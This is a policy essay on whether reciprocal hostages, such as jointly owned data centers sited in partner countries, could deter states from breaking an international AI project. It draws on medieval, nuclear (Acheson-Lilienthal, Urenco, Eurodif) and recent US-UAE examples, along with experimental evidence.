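In the twelfth century Stephen of Blois and his cousin Matilda fought a civil war over the English crown. John Marshal, a minor baron, held Newbury Castle for Matilda. As Friedman tells it, Stephen attacked the castle without success, and John offered to surrender if no relieving army came within three days. Stephen agreed on condition that John hand over his second son, William, as a hostage. Stephen then took his army elsewhere, and John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to make more sons.

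Stephen did not kill William, whom he had come to like. The boy eventually returned to his family and later became one of the most powerful men in England and its regent. The story comes from a biography written shortly after William's death, long after the siege, so its record of John's exact words may not be reliable.

Friedman thinks Stephen's first mistake was to overestimate what the boy was worth to his father. In terms of the deterrence condition, h was smaller than g, and Stephen had no good way to measure h. A giver wants the hostage to seem valuable before the deal and expendable after a breach, so John's answer would have made sense even if he adored his son. Governments could do the same with a data center, calling it vital national infrastructure when they offer it and a collection of outdated chips once they have broken the agreement. It is harder to misrepresent the value of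 an asset that has a market price.

The second difficulty was that Stephen had nothing to gain by carrying out the threat. John had already resupplied the castle, and killing the child would not make it surrender. This is a serious objection to hostages in general. If the giver knows that the holder is rational, the giver expects the hostage to be spared, so the hostage deters nothing, however precious it is. Raub's models leave this problem out because the rules of the game determine when the giver loses the hostage, and nobody has to decide to take it.

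The objection applies mainly to hostages that are worthless to their holder. If John had left a chest of silver, Stephen would surely have kept it. A high α therefore helps deterrence indirectly, by making punishment more likely and so raising q. The enemy has no reason to run away with an ugly princess, but also has no reason to punish the king by keeping her, a defect that the usual reading of the story overlooks.

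Reputation can also give the holder a motive to carry out a threat. Friedman points out that John might have hesitated if Stephen had been known to carry out threats even when they no longer served any purpose, and that being such a man might have helped Stephen win the war. A holder that expects to take many hostages has good reason to be strict with the first. But a shared AI project would have few members and might well have only one serious breach, so reputation would probably matter less there than it did in a long war with many castles.

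A sunk investment avoids the difficulty almost entirely, because the victim can punish a partner that has cheated without harming anything. It only has to stop cooperating, which it will usually want to do anyway.

The holder must not want to take the hostage before a breach, but must want to take it afterwards. The same asset can meet both conditions because a breach reduces what the holder has to lose. In the earlier example, the hostage was worth 8 to the holder, cooperation was worth 5, and the holder had given a hostage worth 4 in return. While the deal lasts, a holder that takes the hostage gains 8 but loses 9. Once the partner reneges, the cooperation is already gone, so the holder gains 8 and loses at most 4.

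If the partner that reneged can still take the holder's own hostage, the holder risks losing 4 to gain 8, and further retaliation that did more than 4 in damage would deter it from acting. Reciprocal hostages make holders less likely to cheat, but also less willing to punish a partner that does. This reluctance would be worst for a disarmed partner facing a state that has just taken sole control of very advanced AI and could retaliate in many other ways.

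A hostage may be worth too little to make the side that gave it keep its promise, even if the holder would harm it without hesitation. Friedman also retells the Norse myth of the wolf Fenrir, who lets the gods bind him only if the god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth as a guarantee that they will release him. The gods break their promise because they want Fenrir captive more than they want Tyr to keep his hand. Fenrir bites off the hand at once but stays bound.

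### Experiments

Laboratory results broadly support the theory. Raub and Keren tested predictions from their model in several experiments. In the model, cooperating through hostages is in both players' interest as long as every threat and promise would be worth carrying out when the time came. They also tested a more cautious rule, maximin, by which a player picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The results supported both. Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, ran further experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

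The evidence for maximin matters for states that would give up their own AI programs. People who choose this way want to be able to bear the worst case, even if it would be irrational for their partner to cause it. Compensation makes the worst case easier to bear. Raub, reviewing this and later experiments, reported that hostages that compensate the victim have a strong effect on trust and cooperation, which gives some empirical support to Williamson's preference for a high α.

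A hostage may also earn more trust if its giver offers it freely. Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) tested this with Japanese university students in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*. In their first experiment, 193 students read a real news report about a musical instrument maker that had recalled electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. They then read that the company had agreed to let outside inspectors into its factory and to close the factory if the inspectors found any deception. Half the students were told that the company had volunteered these terms, and the other half that it had accepted them under pressure from the government and consumer groups. On a five-point scale for honest motives, the students rated the company 3.81 when it had volunteered and 2.77 when it had been pressured.

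In the second experiment, 307 students rated a fast-food chain before and after reading that it had bought chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. Among students who read nothing about inspectors, the chain's score for motives fell by 0.86 points. It fell by 0.70 when others had imposed the inspectors, which was not significantly different, and by only 0.02 when the chain had volunteered for inspection. Whether the inspections were voluntary or imposed mostly affected how students judged the chain's character. They were about equally willing to eat there in both cases, and more willing than if there had been no inspections.

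In their third experiment, Nakayachi and Watabe gave each of 43 students 500 yen, about five dollars, in real money. The students could hand any part of it to a stranger, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The stranger would take the money to another room, where it would triple, and could then come back and share it or leave with everything. Before going, the stranger left behind a wallet and a mobile phone, which were worth more than anyone could gain by leaving with the money. In some sessions the stranger offered to leave them, and in others the experimenter demanded it. Students rated the stranger as more trustworthy when the stranger had offered, at 5.32 on a nine-point scale against 4.20, but they handed over about the same amount of money. Then the experimenter pretended to have made a mistake and restarted the game without the wallet and phone. Students whose stranger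 had offered them now handed over more than before, and the others handed over less.

While the hostage was in place, it was effective whether or not the giver had volunteered it. Goodwill made a difference only after the hostage was gone. The strongest member of a shared AI project would be wise to offer hostages early, before its partners force it to. The partners would be unwise to return them just because the offer made a good impression, since they would have far more to lose than the five dollars, at most, that a student lost by misjudging a stranger.

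*Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2013) compares two ways for players to put themselves at risk. Subjects played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player could raise its own vulnerability, so that punishment by the other player would hurt more. In one version, players chose their vulnerability all at once, without knowing the other's choice. In another, they raised it in small steps and could make each step depend on the other's. Subjects learned to cooperate only when one of these methods was available, and the gradual method led to more vulnerability and more cooperation. A project could imitate the gradual method by having the strongest member place one data center abroad each time a partner closed a laboratory. But these are large steps, and the side that takes the last one has no further step from the other to wait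 for.

These experiments are weak evidence about whether states would meet the execution condition. Players in the third experiment did not have to worry that a powerful stranger would come back and take the wallet by force, and the experimenters, not the injured player, controlled what happened to it. Experimenters also set the gain from cheating, so they can choose a hostage that is certain to exceed it. Governments would have to guess how much sole control of an advanced AI might be worth to a partner that has strong reasons to hide the true figure.

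## Shared nuclear plants and geographic balance

A hostage deters cheating by increasing what the cheater loses, but a joint project can also try to reduce what the cheater gains. In 1946 a group of advisers to the US government proposed doing this for atomic energy through geographic balance, which meant spreading jointly owned plants among nations so that a state that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no lasting lead over the others. Governments never carried out the plan. European states later built joint plants to make nuclear fuel, and in one of those ventures a partner lent more than a billion dollars and never received any fuel.

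### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the new United Nations was about to discuss how to control them. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) drafted a plan for the American side in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The group's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Its other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They wrote for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, so the report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

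*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on bombs. The reactors and separation plants that make the explosive material also have peaceful uses, so an inspector would have to guess what a government meant to do with a legal plant. The report proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, should own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Nations and companies could still operate safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under license. Any uranium mine or separation plant outside the Authority's control would have been illegal whatever its purpose, which would have made cheating much easier to spot.

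A country that hosts an internationally owned plant can send in soldiers to seize it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that the authority could not defend its plants against the host, and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". The report relied instead on other nations having similar plants and stockpiles inside their own borders, so that a seizure need not put them at a disadvantage.

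Because so much depended on where the plants stood, the group expected the authority's charter to include a systematic plan for locating them. The plan would assign the dangerous plants to countries on security grounds, even if other countries had more use for the by-product electricity. A host country could choose the site within its borders and would take delivery of the electricity there. Safer power plants could go to the countries that bid the most for them.

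Balance would not by itself prevent a surprise attack with material from a seized plant. The group therefore wanted plants that were hard to convert to military use, and stockpiles as small as sensible engineering allowed. As far as possible, the authority would also denature its material, contaminating it so that it still worked as fuel but not in a bomb. The group estimated that with these precautions, a host would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Other nations would have that year to respond, because the seizure would be an unmistakable warning.

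### How much of a lead a seizure would bring

An estimate by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, shows the value of having a plant at home. Before the plan appeared, they thought that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives if other countries helped with equipment, and fifteen to twenty years without that help.

Suppose a host seizes its plants, and the other hosts take a month to react and seize theirs. If each host then needs a year to make weapons, the first will have weapons a month before the rest. A state with no plants would get weapons at least four years after the first host, even with help, and perhaps fourteen years or more after it without help. Shared knowledge would have shortened these times, but a large gap would have remained. The plan promised security to "the major powers", and a small country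 without a plant would have had to rely on a friendly host.

The other hosts could respond to a seizure without first building bombs of their own. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) retells a scenario from one of the plan's drafters. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to push the authority's staff aside and seize a factory. He needs about a year to produce a bomb, but in the meantime the other members go to war with conventional weapons, and the factory is their first target.

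All of this depends on the year of warning, the plan's weakest estimate. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal to the UN, put the warning at three months to a year and thought new technology could shorten it. He also believed denaturing had raised false hopes. Wu observed twenty-five years later that nobody had yet shown that denaturing worked in practice.

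Partners in a shared AI project would probably get much less warning than partners in a shared uranium plant. A host that seizes a uranium plant still has to make bombs, but a host that seizes a data center already running the joint AI can use it on the first day, unless the other partners can lock it remotely. A month's lead might also be worth more in AI. A few bombs might not decide a war, but a month of sole access to an AI that speeds up its own development could turn into a much longer lead.

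### Insurance for the victims

A host that seized the authority's plants would lose very little of its own, because the plants abroad would also belong to the authority. The states that took over those plants would be making up for their own losses. Geographic balance therefore works more like insurance for the victims than like a hostage given by the offender.

Insurance can still discourage a seizure by making it less profitable. In the invented figures used earlier, a partner gains 10 by staying in the project and 15 by reneging. If balance reduces the 15 to 9, the partner stays even without posting a hostage. If balance reduces it only to 12, a hostage worth 2 deters reneging as well as one worth 5 would without balance. Balance could therefore help a project whose members cannot find valuable enough hostages.

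If one state breaks the agreement, the others have good reason to take over the plants on their own soil. King Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William Marshal, but a state that takes over its plants is better off at once and needs nobody's permission. Once several hosts had done so, however, there would be an arms race between the national bomb programs that the authority was supposed to prevent. Hosts might therefore tolerate a minor breach, such as the diversion of a little material. They might also react too fast to a false alarm, for fear of being the last to start. The drafters thought it essential that danger signals be "clear, simple, and vivid", which would help with both problems.

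A state with a plant on its own soil also depends less on the project. This protects the state from hold-up, since it can refuse an unreasonable demand and still have a plant, but it also has less to lose if the project collapses. Geographic balance does not create the mutual dependence that held Williamson's oil refiners together.

Baruch thought insurance was not enough. He wanted the treaty to list violations, such as seizing the authority's plants, and to provide for immediate punishment that no Security Council member could veto. Lilienthal and Acheson admitted that their plan was only a warning device, but they considered absolute security unattainable. Their groups unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. The ultimate penalty was war, and a great power willing to fight would not need a treaty clause to do so. Truman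 nevertheless sided with Baruch, and the penalties became part of the American proposal.

### The years before the balance

Geographic balance protects nobody until the plants abroad are running. In 1946 every large plant was in the United States, and so were the bombs, the stockpiles and most of the people with practical experience. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected the authority to take years to reach full operation. It assured American readers that, for those years at least, the authority's facilities would remain in the United States, so the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down.

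The authority's first task would be to gain control of uranium and thorium everywhere. Other nations would have to admit its geologists and hand over their mines, but negotiators had yet to write the schedule for transferring American plants. Acheson's committee pointed out in its cover letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began its work. A country that had given up its uranium by then would have been disarmed, with no plant of its own to fall back on if the United States changed its mind.

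The Americans had reasons for this order. Vannevar Bush, a science adviser on Acheson's committee, argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the plan to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The drafters accepted that the change had to come in steps, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan. They added the section on the transition only because the committee insisted.

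The theory of hostages suggests that the United States could have reassured its partners by leaving something valuable within their reach during the years when only they were exposed. But it is hard to think of a suitable hostage. Enriched uranium on Soviet soil would have been valuable enough to impress Moscow, and for that reason too valuable for the United States to risk losing. Money would have been safer to hand over, but it would hardly have compensated the Soviet Union for facing the world's only nuclear power without a bomb program of its own.

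### Soviet objections and the end of the plan

Baruch presented the American proposal on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a system of control would follow. Under the American order, the Soviet Union had to trust that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, while under the Soviet order the United States had to destroy them and trust that the Soviet Union would then accept controls. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

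The Soviet Union also rejected international ownership itself. Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because the authority would interfere in the internal affairs of states. Two years later another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, added that the authority could hold back a country's economy, and that its inspectors would in effect give American commanders a map of Soviet military targets. The plants meant to reassure Moscow would have stood on Soviet soil, but they would have had an international staff and belonged to an organization in which the Soviet Union could count on few votes. The Joint Chiefs had foreseen part of this difficulty. They doubted that any great power would trust foreign inspectors' reports, and they disliked the idea of having such inspectors in American plants.

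Most other countries accepted the principle of balance. In its second report, in September 1947, the UN's atomic energy commission held that the treaty itself should specify how to distribute plants and stockpiles, so that seizing them would bring as little military advantage as possible. It wanted the treaty to settle this rather than leave it to the authority, because the choice affected world security. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved the report, but the Soviet Union voted against it and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's work in the Security Council in the summer of 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but its endorsement was not binding. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

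The failure is weak evidence about geographic balance. According to Wu, the disputes were over ownership, inspection, the order of the steps, and the veto, and the political stakes between the two powers were too high for any technical scheme to resolve them. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb throughout the talks. A state that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to give up its program for a share in a joint one.

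### Urenco

Joint nuclear plants did appear later, for a more modest purpose. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium. The machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it further for bombs.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop centrifuge enrichment of uranium together, and founded Urenco the following year. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and German power companies own the remaining third. A committee of the three governments supervises it and must agree unanimously on important matters. The first plants were at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. A German plant at Gronau, close to the Dutch border, started up in 1985.

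Each country has a plant at home as insurance in case the partnership fails, and its shares in the plants abroad serve as hostages. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the three plants is worth 90 and each partner owns a third of every plant. A host that seizes the plant on its territory takes 60 from its partners. If they respond by taking its shares in the other two plants, it loses 60. It breaks even on property but loses the benefits of the partnership, so it is better off not seizing the plant.

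By the same calculation, if partners retaliate in this way, a host gains property by seizing plants only when its share of the total capacity is larger than its share of the ownership. A partner that owns a third of the company but has half of the capacity on its soil would gain a sixth of the company's total value. This counts only the plants' value as property and leaves out any military advantage, which the drafters of the 1946 plan cared about most.

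The fact that no Urenco partner has ever seized a plant is weak evidence that siting deterred them, because the three countries were allies with close trade ties and reliable courts, and they had no obvious use for a seized enrichment plant. Their most serious quarrel was about exports. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with nuclear technology, and Urenco was to provide enriched uranium. The Dutch parliament demanded stricter safeguards, and for a time the order and the expansion of the Almelo plant were in doubt. Having a plant on their own soil gave the Dutch some leverage over their partners, and the Germans went ahead with their own plant at Gronau partly to depend less on Dutch consent.

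### Eurodif and Iran

France instead founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and the company built a single large enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France, using French technology. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and Iran, then under the Shah, took its place the next year. Iran owned 40% of a Franco-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, so its indirect stake was 10%. It also lent $1 billion for the plant's construction and another $180 million in 1977. In return, it had the right to buy a tenth of the enriched uranium.

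The plant began production in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear program, including orders for French reactors. It stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. The French side claimed compensation for the broken contracts, and a French court froze the money. When Iran later changed its mind about nuclear power and asked for its share of the uranium, France refused to deliver any.

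The dispute lasted until the end of 1991. By then it had become entangled with French arms sales to Iraq, which was at war with Iran, bombings in Paris, and the kidnapping of French citizens in Lebanon by groups close to Tehran. France repaid $330 million in November 1986 and $300 million in December 1987, and the final settlement brought the total to about $1.6 billion, including interest. American consumer prices were by then roughly two and a half times their 1975 level, so by this measure Iran recovered only about 60% of the purchasing power it had lent. Iran kept its shares but still got no uranium, because France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990.

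By the rule from the Urenco example, the Eurodif plant was badly placed for everyone except France. All of the capacity was on French soil, and the other partners could seize no comparable French property in return. Iran's loan made its position worse. France held the money, which was worth as much to France as to Iran, and could keep it for years while the two sides argued about who had broken the agreement first. For France, the loan was good security against a customer that had cancelled its orders.

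Politics, rather than siting, explains why Iran lost its fuel. Belgium and Spain had no enrichment plants either, but they remained France's allies, kept to their contracts and continued to receive uranium from Tricastin. Iran had a revolution, cancelled its orders and became an adversary. Siting explains why Iran could do so little about the loss. With a plant on its own soil, Iran could have made fuel whatever France decided, and it would have had French property to bargain with.

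France would have had good reason to refuse such an arrangement, because a plant in Iran would have passed to the revolutionary government in 1979, along with the ability to make material for bombs. Spreading plants among the partners gives every host the means to leave, including one whose government later turns hostile. Members of a shared AI project would face the same choice in deciding where to put its data centers. A partner without a data center might be denied its share, as Iran was, but each additional host is another state that could one day run the joint AI alone.

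Balanced siting also does not protect designs, which a thief can copy without seizing a building. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, gained access to Dutch and German centrifuge designs. He took them home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb program. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and the centrifuges that Iran installed at Natanz were descended from Urenco's. Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself.

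## Data centers in partner countries

Members of a shared AI project could avoid Iran's experience with Eurodif by putting data centers in several of their countries. The most detailed plan for this comes from the research organization Forethought. The plan, whose working title is "Intelsat for AGI", is modeled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together.

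### Forethought's plan

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip supply chain depends on them. Taiwan is just as important to the supply chain, but the plan leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, including those that merely agree not to train frontier models. New members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes.

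The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in one or more of the other founding countries. Forethought suggests putting half in the United States partly because this makes the project more attractive to the US government, and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries and its supply is easier to expand than in many of them.

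To keep the United States from taking over the data centers once AGI exists, the plan would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches that can shut down a data center remotely. It would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The United States would own about half of every data center in Germany or Japan and could lose that share if it broke the agreement. The theory of mutual hostages therefore applies to these centers, although Forethought does not describe them as hostages.

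The plan appeared in January 2026 as work in progress. Its author expected many of the details to be wrong and did not plan to pursue that line of research further. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author also reported having become more hesitant about the whole idea. One reason was that ordinary commercial incentives now seemed more likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

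### What the host holds

An advanced AI data center contains specialized chips, software, training data and model weights, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The host can also reach the building, the power supply, the cooling system and any local staff. Some of these are worth nearly as much to the host as to the owner, and others are worth nothing to the host, so the center's α is an average over its parts.

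Suppose, with invented figures, that a center is worth 100 to its owner: 60 for the chips, 30 for the building with its power and cooling, and 10 for the software and the operator's know-how. The building would still be worth 30 to a host that seized the center, because the host could use it as well as the owner did. The chips would work, but their maker would probably stop sending spare parts and updates, which might reduce their value to 50. The know-how would leave with the operator's staff. The host would end up with 80, so α is 0.8.

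A host that could not run the center might still sell its chips. Brookings points out that some chips are easier to steal than others. Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip more than 20 centimeters across, is much harder to take. The value of α will also be higher if most of the engineers are citizens of the host than if they come from other member countries, because citizens may stay after a seizure, willingly or not.

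Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a data center that was a valuable hostage when it opened may be a poor one four years later unless its owner keeps replacing the equipment. If the strongest member stopped sending new chips to its partners' territory but kept buying them for its own, the partners would have an early sign that it might be preparing to leave.

Unlike everything else in the building, the weights can be taken without depriving the owner of its own copy, so they add a great deal to the host's gain from a seizure and little to the owner's loss. If sole command of a working copy is worth 70 to the host in the example, the center is worth 150 to the host and 100 to its owner, and α rises to 1.5. Williamson ruled out an α above 1 because a holder who valued the pledge more than its owner did could simply buy it, but this agreement exists partly to prevent any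 one member from having the weights to itself.

A good hostage would therefore be a data center full of valuable chips with no copy of the weights that the host could use. But the machines that run the joint AI need the weights, so the partners would have to find a way to lock the weights.

### Whose orders the operator follows

A government can claim legal authority over whatever happens on its territory and over what its own companies do abroad. The second claim would let the United States give orders to an American company that runs a data center in Germany. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how many data centers this might affect. They collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data center projects, worth $360 billion in total, in 123 countries other than the United States.

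American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects intended for AI, the American share of the value was 56%. Companies from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value and Chinese companies for 5%. The Chinese figure is probably too low because China publishes little. Richardson and colleagues also could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before governments announced the largest projects in the Persian Gulf.

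According to a separate industry estimate, about 54% of the world's data center capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the US government may have a legal claim over roughly 76% of the total. This figure is rough because it uses investment as a measure of computing power.

As Richardson and colleagues explain, whether a government's legal claim gives it control depends on whether it can enforce the claim, whether the company cooperates, and what the governments have agreed with each other. Suppose the United States and Germany are in a dispute over an American-run data center near Frankfurt. German police can enter the building, cut the power and detain the manager. But the company's head office can lock the accounts and erase the weights from thousands of kilometers away, which would leave Germany with the chips but not the AI.

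If the strongest member offers data centers abroad as hostages but its own companies run them, it can make them less useful to the holder just before it reneges. It would still lose the centers, so they would deter it to some extent, but the victims would get much less compensation.

Who runs the data centers also matters for the project as a whole. Forethought gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of companies that might build the AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If one of them also ran the data centers, the US government could issue orders like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026, and they would affect all of the project's computing power, even though only half of it would be in the United States.

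The partners could require that a company from the host country or another member run each center abroad, but they might have trouble finding enough experienced companies. In Richardson and colleagues' data, domestic companies operated 19% of AI projects by value, and foreign companies from outside the United States and China operated almost none.

### How soon a host could use a seized center

The 1946 plan assumed a period of one year for uranium plants. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for data centers, but the time would certainly be shorter. It depends mostly on what the host's soldiers find when they arrive.

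If the joint AI is running and the staff stay, the host could use it for its own purposes within hours. If the operator has erased the weights and locked the accounts, the host has to install its own software and run whatever model it already has. This might take weeks for a country with experienced engineers and months for one without them. A disarmed partner would be among the slower ones because it would have lost many of its specialists.

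A short delay helps the other hosts as well as the offender, so the offender's lead still depends on how fast they react, as it did with uranium plants. But the partners would have much less time to respond before the offender benefits from breaking the agreement, perhaps a day instead of most of a year.

The partners could decide in advance what each host will do if another host seizes a center, and give the guards standing orders. Because standing orders leave little time to check whether an alarm is false, the partners would also need clear rules about what counts as a seizure, and probably a direct line to the government they suspect.

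### How much each partner should host

The restraint condition compares what a holder gains by seizing a hostage with what it loses. Two partners can use it to decide how to divide data centers between them. Suppose A and B each host data centers that belong to the other. A host that seizes a center gets 80% of its value, so α is 0.8. Continued cooperation is worth 30 to each partner, and a partner whose property is seized always retaliates by seizing whatever it hosts.

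| | Each hosts 100 | A hosts 150, B hosts 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain from seizing B's centers | 80 | 120 |
| A's loss (cooperation and its own centers) | 130 | 70 |
| B's gain from seizing A's centers | 80 | 32 |
| B's loss (cooperation and its own centers) | 130 | 180 |

With equal siting, each partner would lose 50 overall by seizing the other's property. With unequal siting, B would lose 148 by reneging, but A would gain 50 and so has an incentive to seize the centers. To deter A, which hosts 150, B would have to host at least 90 of A's property.

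Equal siting protects both partners' centers even if cooperation becomes worthless, because a partner that seized the other's centers would still give up 100 to get 80. This remains true if both partners double or triple what they place abroad.

It could fail in two other ways. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will dare to retaliate, its expected loss falls from 130 to 80, which equals its gain. And if the centers contain usable weights, so that α is 1.5, A gains 150 and loses 130. Larger centers then increase A's net gain. With 200 on each side, A would gain 300 and lose 230.

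### Half the capacity in one country

Forethought's plan passes the same test. Suppose the project's data centers are worth 100 in total. Half of them are on American soil, and the other owners' 48% share of that half is worth 24. At an α of 0.8, the United States would gain 19.2 by seizing that share. The American share of the centers abroad is 52% of 50, or 26. If its partners took that in return, the United States would lose more than it gained, even without counting the value of cooperation. The plan also passes the simpler test from the Urenco example, because the United States hosts a slightly smaller share of the capacity than it owns.

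Under the plan, the United States would lose more property than it had gained only if nearly all the partners seized the centers they host. If the other eight founders divided the second half equally, which the plan does not specify, each would host 6.25 percent of the total, of which the United States would own 3.25 percentage points. Six of the eight would then have to seize their centers. Each of the six would have to decide separately, and most rely on the United States for their defense.

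Property also matters less here than the balance of computing power. After a seizure, the United States would control half of the project's computing power. The eight partners together would control the other half, but none would have more than an eighth as much as the United States. To match it, they would have to found a second shared AI project in the middle of a crisis.

The draft treaty would also allow one other founder to host the whole second half. This would create a real counterweight to the United States, but seven founders would have no data center and would depend on two hosts instead of one.

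Moving more capacity abroad would work better. If the United States hosted 30 instead of 50, it could gain only about 11.5 by seizing its partners' share. Each of the eight others would host 8.75, of which 4.55 would be American, so three of them could cancel the gain by seizing that share. However, electricity would cost the project more, and the United States would have less reason to join.

The smaller founders each own, on average, slightly less than 2% of the project and host a little over 6% of it. If such a country seized its center, it would gain property worth about 4.9 to it and lose about 1.8 elsewhere. Judged by property alone, each of these eight countries has more reason to renege than the United States does. The prospect of other losses restrains them, above all the loss of access to the joint AI and of good relations with Washington. A small host with no frontier program of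 its own probably values these very highly.

### Matching investment by the United States and the Emirates

No existing arrangement deliberately follows this logic, but an agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has some of its features. In May 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

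Each country would have something valuable within the other's reach. American companies would own most of the chips in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE could seize them, and Emirati funds would own shares of data centers in the United States, where Washington could freeze them. The exchange is also meant to be roughly equal. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) reported that the UAE would match chip shipments with investment dollar for dollar.

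The two sides have moved in steps, resembling the gradual method from the laboratory experiments. The United States issued its first licenses for the project, worth several billion dollars, only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest an equal amount. These licenses covered American companies such as Oracle but not G42, and the timing of later licenses depended partly on further Emirati investment.

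The exposure is less equal than the dollar amounts suggest, because the United States also controls the supply of new chips. In July 2026 it allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a license, and the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). But the approval for G42 and its affiliate Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. Under the rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the two must apply again to keep their approval if they have not become American companies by then. If the UAE seized American data centers, it could not replace their chips from the same source, so α would fall year by year.

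The arrangement is a weak test of mutual hostages. Its published purposes are to attract investment and to keep American technology from reaching China. The governments' short joint statement, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, sets up a working group to monitor progress and contains nothing about seizure or forfeiture. The UAE also relies on American military support, which would probably restrain it even if it had no investments in the United States. Still, the agreement makes it plausible that a state with a large lead in AI will allow very expensive equipment to be placed in a partner's territory if it gets something comparable in return.

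### Leverage for the host, and attacks from outside

Some American analysts see the same exposure as a danger. Brookings warns that if much of the US AI industry comes to depend on facilities abroad, the host states may gain leverage over American decisions, and the United States could not easily undo this because moving data centers is so expensive. A disarmed partner would want the data centers for that leverage, since a hostage reassures its holder only if the giver cannot easily take it back.

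Brookings also expects that the United States might have to promise to defend such facilities, much as the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips has given the United States a stake in defending Taiwan. A host might welcome that promise even more than the leverage. For the United States, it would be a further burden, and a heavier one if the host has dangerous neighbors.

Placing data centers in partner countries can expose them to regional conflicts. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes, and its state media said that the Bahrain site supported US military and intelligence operations. The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems did more damage. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named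 Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a possible target. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

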